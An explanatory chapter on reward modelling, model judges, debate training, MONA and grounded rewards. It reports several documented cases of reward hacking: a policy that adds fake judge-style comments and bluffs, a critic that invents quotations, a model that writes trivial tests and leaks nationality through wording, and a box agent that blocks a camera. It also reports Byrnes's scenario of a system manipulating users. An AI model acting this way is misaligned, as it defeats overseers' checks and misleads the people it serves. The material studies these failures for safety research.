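The experiments so far use one layer of help. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds more layers. As the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes it, people first train an agent with an ordinary reward model on tasks they can judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge a second agent on harder tasks, the second helps them judge a third, and so on.

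Someone judging a summary of a long book, for example, might use one agent to summarise each chapter and another to check quotations. Each agent does a job that is easier to judge than the whole summary, so people could have trained it earlier.

The weakness is that errors can pass from one stage to the next. If a judgement depends on ten chapter reports and each is right 95% of the time, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. A systematic bias can spread the same way, because an early agent that learned to please its judges would help to set the reward for the next one. The survey also raises doubts about whether the feedback is accurate enough in the situations the agent meets and whether people can detect deception in the agents or the reward models. In the experiments on people, one layer of help produced modest and unstable gains, which is little evidence that a chain of several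 layers would work.

### Model judges and written rules

Developers can also replace most of the human judgements with a model's. People write a set of principles, or a rubric that lists criteria and points, and the model applies it to every answer. Training on these judgements is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) is a well-known example that uses written principles. For a summary of the forum post about unpaid rent, a rubric might give one point each for mentioning the rent, including the question about asking the flatmate to leave, and inventing nothing. A summary that met two of the three criteria would earn a reward of 0.67.

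A model judge reduces the errors that come from inconsistency and haste. In the fact-checking study, individual people judged 75.1% of all sentences correctly. Taking a majority vote of several people raised this to 80.6%, so some of their mistakes were scattered and cancelled out. The model could produce 50 verdicts on each sentence and use the most common, which would be expensive with people. A rubric can also leave out things that sway human judges, such as whether an answer agrees with them.

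Other human weaknesses remain. Carro and colleagues measured two of them in Claude Sonnet 4:

- **Attachment to a prior belief.** When its instructions contained a false belief about the subject, the model chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% afterwards.
- **Conformity.** In discussions between three copies of the model, a copy that disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25.1% of the time, while copies in the majority changed theirs 8.2% of the time. Lone copies with the right answer gave way more often than those with the wrong one. Panels made up of different models showed the opposite pattern, so variety among the judges may help.

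A model judge can also be swayed by long and confident arguments, as people can, and training will then exploit this. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, solely on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

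Accuracy on new problems rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The policy learned to add comments written to look like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. It also learned to use authoritative language and to declare that a problem was flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. No rubric could have made the criterion much clearer, so the problem was the judge's ability to apply it.

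### Debate as part of training

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same policy to play two roles, solver and critic. The critic argued that the solution was wrong, and its reward was one minus the solver's. The highest accuracy on new problems was:

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 72.6% |
| Model judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

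The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the correct answers. More usefully, accuracy stayed close to its peak as training continued. Developers without the correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they would not know when to stop ordinary training on a model judge.

Debate created a second opportunity to exploit the judge. In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because attacking them earned more reward. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually produce this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters. But a word limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

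How much a critic helps depends on the pair of models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairs on code and logic problems, and debate did better than a single adviser for three of them. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than just summarising them. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. But a rebuttal from the solver did help the weakened judge in the mathematics experiment, possibly because training had taught that critic to bluff.

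These conditions help explain why debate gives mixed results with model judges. In Carro and colleagues' tests without added beliefs, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

### MONA and the judge's forecast

Critics and rubrics are meant to help the judge recognise bad behaviour. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) assume that the judge will sometimes fail, so their method, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), instead changes what the model can learn from during training.

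Ordinary reward training gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. An agent can therefore learn to take a first step whose only purpose is to make a later reward easier to get. MONA trains each step on its own reward only:

reward for a step = immediate reward + the judge's forecast of how useful the step will be

The forecast lets the agent learn plans that take many steps, as long as the judge can see why each step is useful. Later rewards have no effect on earlier steps, so the agent gets no reward for setting up a trick unless the judge approves of the set-up.

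One of the experiments involved a model that wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The first reward depended on a grader's opinion of the tests, and the second on how many of those tests the program passed. Suppose the rewards are as follows:

| | Grader's opinion of the tests | Share of tests passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

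Ordinary training compares the totals, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the first step on the first column alone, so it favours thorough ones. In the real experiment, ordinary training produced tests that were correct but far too easy, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

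Another experiment shows more clearly what is lost by using MONA. A model had to rewrite invented loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one based on the rewritten text. In this data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the rewritten text did not mention nationality but still conveyed it. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and the model used this hint in its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model did much worse, while the model trained with MONA was unaffected. The MONA model's score levelled off at about the best possible without using nationality, and the model with ordinary training scored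 higher. The designers did not want the extra performance that came from using nationality, but MONA would also lose a legitimate improvement if the judge could not see its value.

### Where MONA fails

The protection depends on keeping results out of the judge's forecast. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast with a trial run. A fixed copy of the model finished each application, and its decision determined the reward for the rewritten text. The hidden hints reappeared, because a text that conveyed the nationality led to better decisions.

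The grader in the test-writing experiment had instructions to check only that the tests were correct. In a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers, Daniel Filan pointed out that a trivial test can be correct, so MONA had no obvious reason to avoid writing one. Lindner replied that the grader, itself a language model, probably also preferred thorough tests. He thinks human judges would behave similarly, giving slightly lower marks to a step that looks odd even if they can't say what is wrong with it.

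That defence fails when the judge foresees a good result but not the bad way of reaching it. Suppose an agent proposes a new company structure, and the judge approves it after correctly predicting high profits, without realising that they will come from fraud. The judge would have had no reason to approve without predicting the profits, and would have refused if they had understood the fraud. Filan and Lindner agreed that such cases are possible, though Lindner expects them to be uncommon.

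MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step, such as flattering the user in one reply. Developers can make the steps smaller so that each is easier to judge, but this restricts the agent further. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

### Rewarding consequences

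Silver and Sutton think the problem is that the judge forms an opinion before the consequences are known, which they call a "prejudgement". An expert who predicts how good a cake will be from its recipe is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted is providing a grounded reward. They argue that relying on prejudgements usually caps performance, because a system can't learn a strategy that its judges undervalue.

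Grounded rewards can come from instruments, such as heart-rate monitors, or from events, such as exam results. Silver and Sutton propose letting users decide which of these matter through a reward function that is itself a neural network. It takes in what the user says and what happens in the world, and produces a single number. If a user wants to get fitter, the network might combine resting heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If the user then reports feeling exhausted, further training could reduce the weight on steps. The system learns from many measurements, and occasional feedback from the user corrects which ones it uses.

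Silver and Sutton sketch this idea but report no test of it. Their evidence comes from games and from checkable rewards in mathematics and code, where the designers already knew which result to reward.

### Move 37 as a test of the ceiling

AlphaGo's move 37 seems an ideal example of a strategy that human judges would have blocked. Farquhar and colleagues write that it first looked like a blunder and baffled top players, and that MONA would have great difficulty producing it.

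Filan, who follows computer Go, gives a different account of how the experts reacted. Lee Sedol was away from the board when AlphaGo played the move. When he came back, he thought about it for a long time and did not treat it as a blunder. The commentators found it unusual but began to see its purpose once it was played. They did not dismiss it, though they could not say it was the best move. Filan thinks a strong amateur would have scored it low before it was played, while a top professional might have scored it high.

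The ceiling therefore depends on what judges can recognise, which is often more than they can do themselves. Lindner, for example, says he often recognises good research proposals that he would never have thought of. Judges can also recognise more if they look further ahead. Filan says that some of the strange openings that Go programs discovered make sense to people after about ten more moves, in a game that typically lasts 200.

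AlphaGo was rewarded for results but still made mistakes. Later, stronger programs rate move 37 as good but rate some of AlphaGo's other surprising moves as bad, so the experts' doubts were sometimes justified. Filan suggested training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's evaluations as the forecast, to see how far it could surpass the amateur. This would measure the limit that human judgement places on the program, which can't be estimated from move 37 alone.

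### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to give reinforcement learning systems safe motives, agrees with Silver and Sutton that learning from experience could produce very powerful systems, but he thinks their proposal for controlling such systems would fail. A sufficiently capable system with the fitness reward might force its user to exercise. Including the user's satisfaction in the reward would not solve this, because the system could pressure or manipulate the user into giving good reports. Letting feedback choose among a hundred signals would not help either if every combination is dangerous when a powerful system pursues it to the limit.

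Silver gave a partial answer in an interview, where he imagined a system that makes too many paperclips, notices that people are becoming distressed, and changes its reward before it does serious damage. Byrnes regards signs of distress as one more measurement that a system could learn to control.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update used thumbs-up ratings from users who had read the replies, and these ratings still pushed the model towards flattery. However, most users probably gave their ratings before acting on the advice, so the ratings were partly prejudgements. Asking the same users a month later might have produced a better reward.

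Byrnes also argues that a system able to foresee developers' corrections and plan around them would be safe only if it cared about people. When a system exploits its reward today, developers change the reward and train it again. He expects this to work for some time, but not with a system that can plan around it, and he says nobody knows a reward that would make such a system care about people. Today's language models learn much of their behaviour from human writing, which he accepts as some reason to believe that their kindness is real. A system trained almost entirely on rewards would lack this influence. People seem to have innate drives that make them care about others, but researchers don't understand these drives well enough to copy them.

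Readers of his critique raised several replies:

- Developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable systems at all, in which case the remedy would arrive along with the danger. Another reader expected the usual repairs to work in every case that developers test and to fail in more extreme ones.
- A system that learns only from its own rewards will tend towards seizing control of the reward signal, so concern for the outside world has to come from somewhere else, such as imitation. Byrnes disagreed, pointing to people who avoid addictive drugs. He also takes the existence of kind and capable people as a sign that a suitable reward probably exists.
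- Copying human social drives may not be enough. Later generations could correct the mistakes of earlier ones, but a powerful AI system might make mistakes that nobody can reverse. Byrnes accepted the risk and described his approach as possibly the least bad one available.

There is good evidence that systems can exploit measurements, including the boat that circled for points and the GPT-4o update. The claim about motives is a prediction about systems that nobody has built. Turner's argument that a trained system need not adopt its reward as a goal makes outcomes such as forced exercise less certain, but it is not a reason to expect good motives.

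### Choosing between foresight and outcomes

MONA and grounded rewards differ when an agent does something that the judge thinks is useless but the measured result is excellent. Training on grounded rewards makes the action more likely, while training with MONA does not. MONA therefore misses an improvement if the result is real, but grounded rewards reinforce the interference if the agent interfered with the measurement.

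The better choice depends on how often each happens and how much harm it does. For example, 100 surprising strategies with excellent measured results might include 95 real improvements worth 1 unit each and five tricks. If each trick does 10 units of harm, adopting all 100 produces a net gain of 45 units. If each does 100, the result is a net loss of 405.

Grounded rewards are the safer choice when the system can't influence the measurement, the measurement covers everything that matters, and a failure does little harm. A game of Go comes close to meeting these conditions, and so does a laboratory that tests the strength of a new material, if its machines are outside the system's control. In such cases, a judge's forecast adds human mistakes without preventing much harm.

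Knowing the outcome can also correct faults that MONA does not. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce sycophancy by showing judges a simulation of what happens when a user follows a chatbot's advice. For example, a judge who sees a bad business plan fail in the simulation would find a flattering reply to it less attractive.

MONA is the safer choice when an agent works through many steps, can alter the tests or records that determine its reward, and could do lasting damage before anyone noticed. One example is an agent that manages a company's computer systems and also maintains the software that detects attacks on them. The judge still has to understand each step well enough to forecast its effects. If the judge can't do this and the agent can alter the tests or records, neither method makes the training safe.

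Developers can also choose a middle option, training each action on the rewards of the next few steps. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in a small simulated world, where an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box, but the agent could block its view with one box and then push both in. When the judge's forecasts were poor, the agent needed to look several steps ahead to do the task well, but an agent that could look far enough ahead learned to block the camera.
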